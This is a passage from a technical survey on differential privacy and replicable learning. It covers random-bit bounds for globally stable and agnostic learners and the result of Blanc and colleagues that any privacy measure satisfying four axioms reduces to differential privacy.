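bits, plus lower-order terms. For η = 1/1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^(−6), the three terms add up to about 33 bits. The algorithm collects votes and selects a winner privately, as before, but with a selection rule that has only about 1/(ηε) possible outputs on any dataset. One can approximate any distribution over K outputs to within δ/2 using log₂ K + log₂(2/δ) random bits, and the small error becomes part of δ. The sample size increases by a factor polynomial in 1/η.

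The converse needs stronger privacy, with ε at most of order 1/√(n log n) and δ at most of order 1/n. At roughly these values, a private algorithm is also perfectly generalising. If the algorithm uses ℓ random bits, it has at most 2^ℓ possible outputs on any one sample. Perfect generalisation implies that, for a typical sample, running the algorithm on a fresh sample gives one of these same outputs with constant probability. One of them must therefore have probability of order 2^(−ℓ), which again gives a deterministic algorithm with stability of that order.

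An algorithm with constant ε can reach the required ε by subsampling, but choosing the subsample takes roughly n · log(1/ε) extra random bits. It is an open question whether some form of subsampling could use only order log(n/ε) extra bits.

Counting bits also gives a result about learning with noisy labels. In the realizable case, a class of finite Littlestone dimension d has a learner whose global stability does not depend on the allowed error α. A 2024 paper by Chase and colleagues showed that this fails for every infinite class in the agnostic case, and asked whether a bound that depends on α is possible. Hopkins and Moran prove that it is. Some replicable agnostic learner needs only

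poly(d) + O(VC(H) · log(1/α))

shared bits, and if d is infinite, no finite number of bits is enough for any α below 1/2. They modify the reduction that runs a clean-label learner on every possible labelling of some unlabelled points. Since n points have at most n^(O(VC(H))) labellings under H, choosing at random among the resulting classifiers lowers the frequency of the good one by no more than that factor.

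*Stability and List-Replicability for Agnostic Learners* (2025) independently gives a bound that is exponential in d and polynomial in 1/α. It shows that the 2020 globally stable learner works for noisy labels with little change. If the best rule is wrong at least two thirds of the time, either labelling everything 0 or labelling everything 1 does better.

### Four axioms for privacy

Differential privacy protects a record even from an attacker who knows all the others. This is a demanding standard, and several papers have proposed weaker definitions that only protect typical datasets. In *Differential privacy from axioms*, Blanc and colleagues ask whether any such definition could make substantially more tasks possible. They consider measures that give every algorithm a number, with lower numbers meaning more privacy, and count an algorithm as private if its number is at most 1. A measure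 has to satisfy four axioms:

1. **Preprocessing.** Reordering the records, or replacing each value by another according to a fixed map, does not raise the algorithm's number.
2. **No blatant violation.** A private algorithm never lets an attacker recover 90% of the n records on average, when no value has probability above 1/(100n²).
3. **Strong composition.** If ℓ algorithms each have number v, running them all on the same data is private whenever v · ℓ^c is at most 1, up to logarithms, for some constant c below 1.
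4. **Linear scaling.** For large enough k, an algorithm with k times as many records can solve the same tasks with a number of order 1/k.

The theorem states that any algorithm private under such a measure has an (ε, δ)-differentially private counterpart that solves the same tasks. The counterpart's failure probability is at most a constant factor higher, and the number of records it needs grows only polynomially in n, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the inverse of the failure probability. The measure has to satisfy strong composition only for analyses fixed in advance.

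The core of the proof shows that running many relabelled copies of an unstable algorithm exposes its data. For example, an algorithm might return one bit indicating whether most of its m records are even. If the records are uniformly random, two samples give different answers about half the time. Randomly relabelling the values before running the algorithm changes the question to whether most records lie in a random half of the domain. One answer reveals very little about any record, but the answers for many random halves together rule out every dataset that differs much from the real one.

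For a general algorithm, suppose its output distributions on two random samples with no records in common are at average total variation distance ρ. Blanc and colleagues prove that, after a random relabelling, its output distributions on any two fixed datasets that differ in d of their m records are at average distance at least

ρ · d/(2m).

To see why, we can walk from one random sample to another that shares no records with it, replacing about d records at a time. We can choose the steps so that each pair of consecutive samples has exactly the same distribution as a random relabelling of the two fixed datasets. The walk has at most 2m/d steps, and the distances along it must add up to at least ρ.

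Each relabelled copy therefore gives a little evidence against every dataset that is far from the real one. The attacker needs a number of copies proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible datasets. For 1,000 records, each with 10^8 possible values, there are about 2^18,000 datasets, so the attacker needs on the order of 18,000 copies, times a constant that depends on ρ. In general, once the domain is reduced to about m² values, m copies are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

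The second axiom implies that these copies together are not private. Strong composition then implies that at least one copy has a number above about m^(−c), and the preprocessing axiom implies that the original algorithm does too. Any algorithm with a lower number is therefore TV-indistinguishable, and the refined vote across blocks makes it differentially private.

Linear scaling brings the number down far enough. With m = kn records it is about 1/k, which has to be below (kn)^(−c). Solving for k gives a total of

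m = n^(1/(1−c))

records. For c = 1/2, the exponent for differential privacy, this is n², by the same calculation that made subsampling quadratic. For c = 0.9 it is n^10. Blanc and colleagues put the cost at about n² for c = 1/2 if the domain is not too small. Their general bound, which also covers small domains, is at least of order n⁶.

Approximate privacy satisfies the axioms if one expresses both ε and δ in terms of a single number v, for example with ε proportional to v^(4/5) and δ to v^(8/5)/n³. Rényi privacy with α = 2 also satisfies them. Pure privacy does not, because its ε grows in proportion to the number of analyses.

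### What happens without strong composition?

Blanc and colleagues show that dropping any one of the axioms allows measures that nobody would call privacy. If c may equal 1, one such measure assigns a value proportional to k/n to an algorithm that publishes the first k of its n records. Under this measure, publishing half of the dataset counts as private. Taking the square root of the value appears to restore strong composition, since ℓ equal disclosures then raise it only by a factor of √ℓ. But the square root shrinks only as 1/√n when the dataset grows, which violates linear scaling.

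An older definition of TV-stability has the same weakness. It limits the total variation distance between the output distributions on any two datasets that differ in one record, which is differential privacy with ε = 0. This distance can grow in proportion to the number of analyses. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that, for any constant limit, every class with finite VC dimension has a learner that is stable in this sense, because an ordinary learner can run on a small random subsample. These classes include thresholds on the real line, which have no replicable learner and no differentially private learner under the usual requirement that δ be much smaller than 1/n.

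The theorem about the axioms assumes that the sets of possible records and outputs are finite, because its proof relabels the values with a uniformly random permutation, which does not exist for an infinite set. The resulting private algorithm may also be slow, because linear scaling requires only that a suitable algorithm exists and does not limit its running time.
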